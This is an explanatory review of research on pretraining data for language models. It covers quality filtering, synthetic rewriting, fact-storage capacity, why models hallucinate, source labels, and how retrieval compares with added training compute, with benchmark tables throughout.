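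The best filter in the team's own trials was a very simple classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words. The team trained it on about 200,000 examples of good text and the same number of random web pages, then kept the 10% of the pool that most resembled the good examples. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots, and from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that readers' votes decided which forum answers counted as good.

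The choice of examples made a large difference. The table shows how models with 7 billion parameters scored on 22 tests, where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Examples of good text | Share of pages kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and forum explanations | 10% | 41.0 |
| Instructions and forum explanations | 15% | 39.8 |
| Instructions and forum explanations | 20% | 38.7 |
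| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages that Reddit users linked to) | 10% | 34.7 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 |

Selecting web pages that resemble Wikipedia produced a worse model than selecting pages that resemble instructions and popular forum answers, even though Wikipedia has editors and citations. This doesn't mean the forum is more accurate, because a page can resemble an encyclopedia without anyone having checked it. The tests also measure how well a model answers questions, which the instructions and forum answers demonstrate.

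Two other trials came closer to testing trusted sources. The first filtered pages by PageRank, a rough measure of reputation based on the links that lead to a page. Smaller models trained on the top fifth of pages scored 26.1, compared with 27.5 without that filter and 30.2 with the word-based classifier. The second replaced a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, research papers, code and answers from technical forums. This helped models trained on weaker web collections but lowered the score of a model trained on the DCLM selection from 31.1 to 29.9.

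A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the filtered data and some extra code and mathematics, scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computing power to train.

Leaked test questions could explain part of such gains, because exam questions look like the text these classifiers select. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, reports an experiment in which researchers planted 35 benchmark documents in a corpus and ranked every document by quality score. Keeping the top 5% as ranked by the DCLM classifier would make a leaked question about 20 times as common in the training text. Li, Fang and colleagues had already removed the MMLU questions they could find and retrained the model, and its score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. Exact copies therefore seem unimportant, though the search would have missed reworded ones.

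### An earlier test of quality, toxicity and age

Before either project, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to measure the effects of choices that developers had mostly made by intuition. Their quality classifier, which Google had used, compares pages with Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They applied it to C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, and fine-tuned each model before testing it.

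Removing the worst-scoring 9% of the text improved question-answering results by 2.5% on average, even though removing text usually does harm. Keeping only 46% of the text still gave slightly better results than no filtering. Removing the best-scoring text instead lowered results by 3.1%.

Models trained without the most insulting, obscene or threatening text produced less of it, but they were also worse at recognising it, which matters for a model that moderates a forum. The strictest toxicity filter also lowered question-answering results by 2.7%. Quality filters unexpectedly made models more likely to produce toxic text. Books may be part of the reason, since they scored high for quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than most other sources.

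Longpre and colleagues also trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned each one on examples from various years and tested it on news, tweets and scientific papers. Each year between the pretraining data and the test lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average. This loss is small, but fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test did not remove it. A quality filter would not remove it either, since outdated text can be well written.

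### Why the best threshold depends on compute

A strict filter leaves less text, so a developer with a large training budget has to train the model on the same pages repeatedly. Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of web text. The first time a model trains on them, the best 10 billion are worth three points per billion and the rest are worth one. Each further pass over the same text is worth 20% less than the one before.

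| Tokens the developer can afford to train on | Best 10 billion only | No filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 30 points (one pass) | 12 points (a random tenth) |
| 100 billion | 134 points (ten passes) | 120 points (one pass) |
| 200 billion | 148 points (20 passes) | 216 points (two passes) |

The filtered text can never yield more than 150 points, however long training lasts. These values are invented, but Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured the same pattern in models that match images with captions. They started with 128 million captioned images and used a popular filter to select a tenth of them. When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered set scored 7.5 points higher. Beyond about 450 million examples, when the model had seen each filtered image about 35 times, training on the unfiltered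 set gave better results.

Language models can tolerate a good deal of repeated text if the developer adjusts the training. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, trained a model with 12.6 billion parameters on the DCLM selection. With the usual settings, the model scored 55.0 when all the text was fresh and 48.9 when it was trained ten times on a tenth as much text. Doubling the weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small and discourages memorising, raised the second score to 52.3. This beat the score from a single pass over the larger collection from which DCLM had selected its best tenth. Fang and colleagues accept that the larger collection would probably give better results if data became much scarcer than computing power.

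In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters to a sample of 670 million tokens from raw Common Crawl, then trained models of various sizes on the raw and filtered versions for many passes. They measured how well each model predicted text from cleaner collections, including FineWeb-Edu. With little computing power, the raw sample gave the worst results. For models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training, it gave better results than all five filtered versions. Even adding pages with their words in random order eventually helped. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process junk separately, so it doesn't interfere with what the model learns from good text.

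Their result is a poor reason to stop filtering now. They estimate that training on the whole DCLM pool would overtake training on RefinedWeb, a fairly loose filter, at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, and they extrapolate from samples of 10 billion tokens or less. Filters still help with more ordinary amounts of compute. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports clear gains over random selection on eight tests for models trained on 172 billion tokens. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), small German models did better with repeated passes over a strictly filtered set than with a random selection.

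A developer can also keep the weaker text and label it. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), every document carried a tag for its quality. Models trained on all the tagged text did better than models trained on only the best of it, and the advantage grew with the training budget.

### Rewriting weak pages

Rewriting is another way to avoid running out of text. In *Nemotron-CC* (2024), Su, Kong and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA wanted enough data for training runs of 15 trillion tokens. A run that long would take more than 11 passes through FineWeb-Edu. They estimate that FineWeb-Edu contains only 0.2 trillion distinct tokens once near-copies are removed, so a model would see much the same material about 75 times.

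Three classifiers scored each page, and only the highest score counted, which let more pages through. A model with 12 billion parameters then rewrote the low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia, to remove errors and clutter. It turned the high-scoring pages into summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. The finished dataset had 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion were rewritten text.

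Rewriting the weak pages raised the average over ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0. In a separate comparison, replacing half of the repeated copies of good pages with rewritten versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, scored 70.3% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 65.3%. The two models were about even on the other nine tests.

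Despite the gain from rewriting weak pages, the MMLU score fell from 48.2% to 47.1%. Su and colleagues suspect that rewriting may have introduced false information, but they did not check whether the rewritten pages were accurate or faithful to the originals. A drop of one point could be chance, but a rewriter that changed facts such as dates while tidying pages would also cause this kind of damage.

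DatologyAI (2025), a company that sells data curation, reports larger gains in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, which compared models with 8 billion parameters on 14 tests. Training on BeyondWeb, the company's own rewritten data, gave an average score of 63.7%, against 61.1% for Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text and 56.6% for RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. The company rewrote pages it had already selected for quality, so the seven-point lead over RedPajama reflects selection as well as rewriting. In another experiment, a model trained on plain summaries of web pages did about as well as one trained on Cosmopedia, which is further evidence that synthetic text does more than pass on a stronger model's knowledge.

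### What the scores measure

Different quality classifiers can favor very different pages, which suggests that quality is not a single property of a page. Su and colleagues compared the pages that scored highly on the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers in one Common Crawl snapshot. Of the pages that scored highly on at least one classifier, only 10% scored highly on both.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) show in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that a perfect classifier of the DCLM type would give each page the score *g* / (*g* + *w*), where *g* is the probability of finding such a page among the good examples and *w* the probability of finding it in ordinary web text. A page can therefore score well because it is unlike most of the web, even if it is not very typical of the good examples. In their experiments, strict filtering raised models' scores on science questions but often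 made them worse at predicting the good examples. They conclude that the benefit comes mainly from removing bad pages, and that the classifier's scores reflect something close to similarity of style or subject.

A change in style alone can get a page past a quality filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style and told it to keep the information unchanged. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from NVIDIA. Between 5% and 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, failed before the rewrite and passed after it. Some of those pages may have become better teaching material, as NVIDIA's results suggest. But a faithful rewrite keeps any errors in the original, and someone could use the same method to get propaganda into training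 data.

Quality classifiers can also give low scores to trustworthy sources with an unfamiliar style. Longpre and colleagues found that theirs scored academic papers and PubMed, a collection of biomedical research, as low quality. They stress that they had no ground truth for quality and used the word only to mean that a document had triggered the classifier.

None of these methods checks a page's claims against evidence. Llama 3 may have given lower ratings to some pages that contradicted what it had learned in training, but its task was to rate educational value, and one wrong digit in a date would barely change the score from the small classifier trained on its ratings. Filtering can still remove falsehoods incidentally, if they tend to appear in badly written pages.

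Even unfiltered web text may rarely contradict textbook facts. Mohri and colleagues had GPT-5 mini compare Common Crawl pages with exam questions and their correct answers in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics. Pages that supported the answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least twelve to one, though most pages did neither. This was a brief check on settled knowledge, and the ratio could be much worse for facts that changed recently.

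## Does cleaner training data make a model's facts more reliable?

Better training text mostly improves skills, such as solving problems and writing code. Recall is a separate ability, because a fact such as a stranger's birthday can't be worked out by reasoning. The Phi models were very good at solving problems for their size, but they recalled facts no better than other small models, and often worse.

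### What the Phi models can recall

The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) includes two tests that show the difference between reasoning and recall. MMLU uses multiple-choice exam questions, and a model can often reason its way to the right answer. TriviaQA's questions come from trivia websites, and a model without a search engine has to remember the answer.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU | TriviaQA |
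|---|---|---|---|
| phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| phi-3-small | 7 billion | 75.7% | 58.1% |
| phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 78.0% | 73.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 61.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 63.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 66.5% | 67.7% |

phi-3-mini scored higher than the Mistral, Gemma and Llama models on MMLU and lower than all of them on TriviaQA. Microsoft's explanation is that such a small model doesn't have the capacity to store much factual knowledge, and it suggests adding a search engine. It gives one demonstration, in which phi-3-mini answers a question about the Winter Olympics wrongly from memory and correctly with search.

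Size is only part of the explanation. phi-3-small has almost twice as many parameters as phi-3-mini but scored six points lower on TriviaQA. It also scored 17 points lower than Mistral 7B, which is the same size. The choice of training data probably accounts for much of that gap. Microsoft removed some facts, such as the results of individual Premier League football matches, to leave more of a small model's capacity for reasoning. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) calls learning knowledge "an explicit non-goal" of the Phi research.

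The pattern continued with phi-4. SimpleQA is a set of short questions about obscure facts, mostly from Wikipedia. One asks by how many votes Freeman Freeman-Thomas beat George Sandys in the 1906 Bodmin by-election. Abdin and colleagues report these scores:

| Model | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 84.8 | 3.0 |
| phi-3-medium (14 billion) | 77.9 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 79.9 | 5.4 |
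| GPT-4o mini (size undisclosed) | 81.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 86.3 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o (size undisclosed) | 88.1 | 39.4 |

Abdin and colleagues report TriviaQA results only relative to phi-3-medium. Straight after pretraining, phi-4 scored 0.7 points lower than phi-3-medium on TriviaQA, but 10 points higher on a harder version of MMLU. The researchers also found that models trained only on synthetic text hallucinated more. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the shortfall on TriviaQA fell from 14.8 points to 7.7.

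Part of phi-4's low SimpleQA score is deliberate. At first, phi-4 almost never said it didn't know something. If someone asked for the 297th-ranked tennis player, it would make up a plausible answer. To change this, the team ran phi-4 several times on each of a large set of trivia questions, then trained it to answer the ones it usually got right and decline the ones it usually got wrong. They also trained it to decline unanswerable questions, which GPT-4o produced by altering real ones, for example by replacing Amelia Earhart with "Edgar Greenwood" in a question about when she crossed the Atlantic.

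SimpleQA's main score, the F-score, barely rewards this change. It combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions attempted. Abdin and colleagues illustrate the problem with invented figures. The last column below adds a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, much as AA-Omniscience does.

| Behaviour on 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined | F-score | Right minus wrong |
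|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 6 | 94 | 0 | 6.0% | −88 |
| Usually declines | 3 | 3 | 94 | 5.7% | 0 |

The cautious model gives 3 wrong answers and the other gives 94, yet the cautious model's F-score is slightly lower. Before the extra training, phi-4 scored higher than Qwen 2.5. The published score therefore makes phi-4 look less reliable than it is. But learning to decline added no knowledge, and Abdin and colleagues say that models of this size can answer only 5% to 10% of SimpleQA questions correctly.

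### How many facts fit in a model?

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge a model can hold. They generated biographies of invented people, each with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and trained models from scratch only on these. Because they drew almost every detail at random, they could calculate how much information the biographies contained. For example, a birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, so recording it takes about 16 bits, and recording a whole biography takes about 50 bits.

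Models of many sizes and shapes could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but only if each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training, usually in varied wording. With 100 exposures, they stored about one bit per parameter. Compressing a fully trained model's weights to four bits each reduced its capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Microsoft used four-bit compression to run phi-3-mini on an iPhone, so all three figures are relevant to a model of that size.

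| Condition | Bits per parameter | Capacity with 3.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 | 7.6 billion bits |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 3.8 billion bits |
| 1,000 exposures, then four-bit compression | 0.7 | 2.7 billion bits |

The largest of these capacities would hold about 150 million of the invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Wikipedia makes up just over a fifth of the words in that combined text, so if the knowledge is spread evenly, Wikipedia's facts would take up about 3 billion bits and would fit in phi-3-mini.

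This estimate is very rough because a real model also needs its weights for grammar, code and reasoning, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models had little to learn except biographies. Still, it suggests that lack of space was not the main reason phi-3-mini missed over a third of the TriviaQA questions. How often each fact appeared in its training data probably mattered more.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested what happens when useful text is mixed with junk. One training token in eight came from the biographies they wanted the model to learn. The rest came from a pool of biographies of 100 million other people, so large that most of them never appeared in training. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model had stored only about a twentieth as much useful information as it would have without the junk.

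Longer training made up most of the loss. The model trained with junk stored a third as much after 300 exposures as the junk-free model had after 100, and about three quarters as much after 1,000. Mohri and colleagues similarly found that large models can tolerate unfiltered text if they are trained on it for long enough.

Labelling the useful text was a much easier remedy. Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, and after 100 exposures the model stored half as much as the junk-free model, compared with a twentieth without the token. Nothing in the training explained what the token meant, but the model learned to treat it as a sign of text worth storing because the facts that followed it kept recurring. They compare the token to a web domain such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page.

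These results support filtering as a way to improve recall, but the junk in the experiment did harm because its facts came up too rarely for the model to learn them, not because they were false. Allen-Zhu and Li generated it in the same way as the useful text, and junk that repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people did no harm. By the same logic, a falsehood that thousands of websites repeat would take up very little of a model's capacity, while a long list of true but obscure facts would interfere with learning everything else.

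### Why rare facts are hard to learn

Many facts people ask about appear rarely in the training text. To measure the effect of this rarity, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about the city where Dante was born, their software counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The count was approximate. When they checked 300 of these documents by hand, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

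The relationship was strong even with this rough measure. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

People who could read the relevant text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. To test the cause directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, the cleaned web collection, and then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with only a few because the first model could rarely answer them anyway.

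Adding another corpus may not help much, because different corpora tend to cover the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora, including Wikipedia and several web collections, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their document counts.

Larger models did better, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that BLOOM would need 10¹⁸ parameters to match people, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵. Either figure is a poor guide to current models because training sets have grown. The largest models of the time trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while even the small phi-3-mini trained on 3.3 trillion. Supplying a relevant Wikipedia paragraph with each question worked much better than increasing model size, and models then did best on the rarest facts.

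This makes it hard to improve a model's facts by adding reliable sources, because the most authoritative source for a fact may state it only once. For example, the regulation that moved the AI Act's start date is a single document, so adding it to a corpus of trillions of tokens would probably change the model's answer very little. The developer would have to repeat the new date many times or remove the older guides that contradict it.

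### Errors from error-free text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, under fairly general conditions, a pretrained model would still produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. To show a model producing falsehoods, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in the right season.

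Kalai and colleagues' proof starts with the easier task of judging whether a statement is true. Any language model can attempt this, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and those above a cut-off can be judged true. They imagine testing these judgments on an equal mix of true statements and random errors, and show that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of wrong judgments, less some small corrections. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore get birthdays wrong when it writes about them.

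Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but they can't infer one person's birthday from another's. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on errors from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. This limit extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) to cover questions and the option of declining to answer.

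Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all correct, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. That proportion gives an estimate that about a fifth of any further birthday statements from the same kind of text would concern people whose birthdays the training text never mentioned. The pretrained model has no information about those birthdays. But it has learned to follow such questions with a date about as often as its training text does, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

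With these numbers, the theorem gives a 99% chance that the error rate is at least

20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − δ = 18% − δ

The 0.5% comes from comparing the few acceptable answers with the 364 wrong ones, and the 1.5% allows for chance in the sample. δ measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the probabilities the model assigns and how often things occur in the text. It is usually small after pretraining, because if raising or lowering a whole group of probabilities would improve the model's predictions, training would normally have done so already. Even a model that reproduced all 100 million statements perfectly would still be subject to the limit, because the errors come from birthdays missing from its training data.

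The theorem assumes that every training statement is true, that each fact is random and has only one possible wording, and that the questions cover the same mix of people as the text. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors where these conditions fail. However, errors can fall when facts are not random, because a model can sometimes infer an unseen fact from ones it has seen.

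A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because "I don't know" would appear far more often in its output than in ordinary text. The limit therefore applies to pretrained models, and later training can teach a model to decline, as Microsoft did with phi-4.

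Benchmarks give developers little reason to train models to say "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for that response and the other gave only partial credit. They suggest telling the model how confident it must be to answer and penalizing wrong answers accordingly. If the threshold is *t* and a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. At a 90% threshold, the penalty is nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

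Cleaner text should help more with falsehoods that a model copies from its training data. Kalai and colleagues mention this kind of error but don't analyse it formally. Microsoft's phi-3-small scored 70.2% on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Llama 3 8B scored 63.2% and Mistral 7B 53.0%, even though both recalled more trivia than phi-3-small. Perhaps the text that Microsoft chose for its educational value contains fewer popular misconceptions. But training after pretraining also reduces misconceptions, and the models differed in that too, so these scores are weak evidence about the pretraining text.

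### Teaching facts through varied repetition

If a model learns a fact only after training on it many times, a developer can generate the extra repetitions. Lin and colleagues at Meta did this with a method they call Active Reading. They ask a model to suggest ways of studying a document, such as putting its events on a timeline or writing quiz questions about it. The model then applies each suggestion to the document, and they train on the resulting text.

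The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with two collections of documents: the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 SimpleQA questions, and the company filings behind FinanceBench, a set of questions about finance. They generated about 4 billion words of training text with each method, then tested the model without access to the documents. The last row below shows the original model's results when it was given the right document.

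| Additional training | SimpleQA questions from Wikipedia | FinanceBench (finding information) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| None, but with the right document supplied | 65.9% | 84.7% |

Every row that involved training used the same sources, so the differences come from how the text presented the facts. Lin and colleagues point out that the Wikipedia articles would already have appeared several times in the pretraining data of any mainstream model. They attribute Active Reading's success to variety. The generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the tested facts, but their wording was more repetitive.

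The test articles made up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia, and the method's accuracy fell substantially when Lin and colleagues expanded the set to four or sixteen times its size. The wrong answers were often plausible. For example, one model's output listed Geoffrey Hinton as the 2010 winner of an engineering award that he had won in another year. Lin and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by making larger weight updates and mixing in a lot of ordinary pretraining text.

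They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, which produced a trillion tokens. The resulting model, WikiExpert, had only 8 billion parameters.

| Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3 | 64.3 |
| WikiExpert (8 billion parameters) | 23.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 17.1 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 24.9 | 82.9 |

WikiExpert recalled obscure facts about as well as a model more than 80 times its size, so small size alone does not explain phi-3-mini's low scores. The improvement on TriviaQA was much smaller. The training also took a lot of compute. It covered 8 trillion tokens, counting repeats, and half of them were there to teach the contents of a single encyclopedia. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the right article, it answered 90.6% of the Wikipedia questions, and they accept that retrieval still has a substantial lead.

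Active Reading doesn't make the source more reliable, so a model trained with it would learn the mistakes in a Wikipedia article as thoroughly as the facts.

### Labelling the source

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with a special token suggests another approach: telling the model where each document came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried this with real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's domain name above each document. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model trained with domain names throughout scored more than five points lower than an ordinary model when its input had no domain name.

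They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, the filtered web collection, and averaged the scores on ten tests.

| Label above each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| None, with 240 billion tokens of text | 56.7 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Domain name replaced by a random string | 56.7 |
| Topic chosen by a language model | 56.6 |

With domain names, the model reached the same average using a third less text. Random strings worked just as well as long as every page from a site had the same string, so the benefit didn't depend on the model recognising a name such as Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn which groups of documents are most useful and prioritise them, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models seem to have done. They also suggest that it may better organise what it learns when related documents share a label.

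Both explanations could be true even if the label didn't indicate accuracy. The tests also provide little evidence about recall, because most of them measure common sense or school science, and they don't include TriviaQA or SimpleQA. The MMLU score rose by only 0.2 points. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences between individual tests may be due to chance.

Labels can also influence a model's answers after training. Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia website, factmonster.com, above questions from a common-sense test, and the model's score rose from 54.7% to 60.9%. With the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, the score fell to 53.6%. The model had evidently learned to associate web addresses with different kinds of text. But invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also raised scores, so a label can help even when the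 website doesn't exist.

Later studies compare other labels. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) tests full web addresses, topics and the educational scores from FineWeb-Edu, and reports that addresses made the model's predictions improve faster during training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) adds more precise educational scores and tries placing labels after the text as well as before it. Educational scores still don't measure whether a page is accurate when they are used as labels.

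*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) uses labels for a different purpose. Each document in the pretraining corpus has its own identifier, and further training teaches the model to give the identifier of a supporting document with its answer. If this worked reliably on a large corpus, a reader could check where the model learned a fact, which is normally impossible without retrieval, but would still have to decide whether to trust the document.

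None of these experiments compares a model trained on more truthful sources with one trained on less truthful sources. A direct test would need two corpora that covered the same subjects in similar prose and mentioned each fact equally often, but differed in how many of their statements were true. Otherwise, a better result could come from clearer writing or more repetition. Studies that plant false text in training data do vary its truthfulness, but they mainly examine attacks, not how much a developer would gain by choosing better sources.

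## How far can retrieval stand in for more pretraining?

A model can recall a rare fact only if the fact appears many times in its training data, but a retrieval system needs only one document that states it. Searching a large collection of documents might therefore replace some pretraining. Researchers have measured how much by varying model size, the amount of training data and datastore size.

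### Early retrieval models

*REALM* (2020) describes one of the first language models that learned to search during pretraining. The training program hid some of the words in a sentence, and the model retrieved documents that might help to fill the gaps. If x is the incomplete sentence, y the missing words and z a document, the model's probability for the right words is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | z, x)

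where the sum runs over the documents. The first factor is the probability of choosing a document, and the second is the probability of the missing words given that document. Training could improve the search as well as the predictions, because choosing a document that made the missing words more likely raised the total. Nobody had to label documents as relevant.

Later that year, Patrick Lewis and colleagues popularised retrieval-augmented generation with a model that wrote its answers from retrieved Wikipedia passages. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) presented RETRO, which on some datasets matched ordinary models with ten times as many parameters. Only a modest part of the gain came from leaked test text. Atlas (2022) learned new tasks from a few examples, and its operators could update its documents without retraining it.

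*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that RETRO's developers used their trillion-token database only to test how well the model predicted text, and switched to Wikipedia for other tasks. Nobody had shown whether a collection that large would help ordinary models answer questions.

### A datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens

Shao and colleagues built MassiveDS, an open datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens, to find out. About 83% of the tokens are general web text, and the rest includes books, research papers, encyclopedia articles and code. For each question, an existing search model with 177 million parameters retrieved three passages of up to 256 words. The language models needed no special training.

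Building a separate index for every datastore size would have taken too much computation, so the team searched the full collection once, saved the 1,000 best passages for each question, and deleted some at random to imitate a smaller collection. To imitate one a tenth of the size, they kept each passage with a probability of 10% and gave the model the best three of the hundred or so that remained. A search of a real one-tenth sample would almost always have returned the same three.

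The table shows results for Llama-2 7B. Natural Questions consists of real search-engine queries, and MedQA comes from medical exams.

| Test | Without retrieval | With MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1% | 77.0% |
| Natural Questions | 26.6% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | 45.8% | 49.3% |
| MedQA | 36.6% | 39.4% |

On the two factual tests, Llama-2 7B with retrieval from fewer than 100 billion tokens of documents beat both Llama-2 13B and the newer Llama-3 8B, neither of which used retrieval. In Pythia, an older family of open models, the 1-billion-parameter model matched the 12-billion-parameter one when it could search 100 billion tokens. Retrieval never made a smaller Llama model outperform a larger one on MMLU or MedQA, where answering takes more than finding a passage.

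Indexing text also takes far less computation than training on it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, while indexing takes about two per parameter of the much smaller search model. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, training on a token takes 42 billion operations and indexing it takes 0.35 billion, a ratio of about 120. Shao and colleagues found that models with retrieval scored higher for the same total computation in training and indexing. Their total leaves out the computation used to answer questions, which retrieval increases because the model has to read the retrieved passages every time.

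Retrieval helped Pythia models on factual questions about as much as it helped OLMo, a family trained on several times as much text, of higher quality. On MMLU and MedQA, however, OLMo improved with retrieval, while even the 12-billion-parameter Pythia scored close to random guessing with the full datastore. Shao and colleagues suggest that models learn to copy a fact from a passage early in training, but that reasoning with a passage takes a more capable model.

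### What is retrieval worth in training compute?

In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model fails to learn from its own training data. They trained five models, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, on a mixture that included DCLM, FineWeb-Edu, Wikipedia, research papers and mathematics. They then let each model search the same collections, which total about 1.2 trillion tokens, and used a reranker to sort the top 100 documents.

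They expressed the benefit as a compute multiplier, the number of times more training compute the model would need to reach the same score without retrieval. To estimate it, they fitted a curve to the five models' MMLU scores without retrieval:

score = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + e^(−0.7968 × log₁₀(x / 2.48×10²²)))

Here x is the number of operations used in training. The score starts at 0.25, the result of guessing, and cannot exceed 0.9407, a ceiling taken from a study of errors in MMLU itself.

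The second-smallest model used 1.90×10²² operations and scored 60.2% alone and 69.4% with retrieval. Let x be the compute needed to score 69.4% without retrieval. At a score of 0.694, the fraction equals 0.444, so the exponential term is about 0.555 and log₁₀(x / 2.48×10²²) is 0.74. That makes x about 1.36×10²³, or 7.2 times what the model used.

Part of that 7.2 comes from error in the fit. The curve predicts that this model would score 57.9% without retrieval, but it scored 60.2%. According to the curve, a score of 60.2% should take 2.78×10²² operations, and reaching 69.4% should take 4.9 times as many. The last column below applies this correction to every model.

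| Parameters | MMLU alone | MMLU with retrieval | Published multiplier | Multiplier with both scores placed on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 | 4.0 |

The average multiplier is 4.9 with the published method and 5.0 with the correction, so the main result is sound. The trend is less certain. Fang and colleagues report that the multiplier rises at first and then falls to 2.9 at the largest scale. With the correction, it falls from the start and levels off at about 4, because the largest model scored a little below the curve. Five models are too few to show which pattern would continue.

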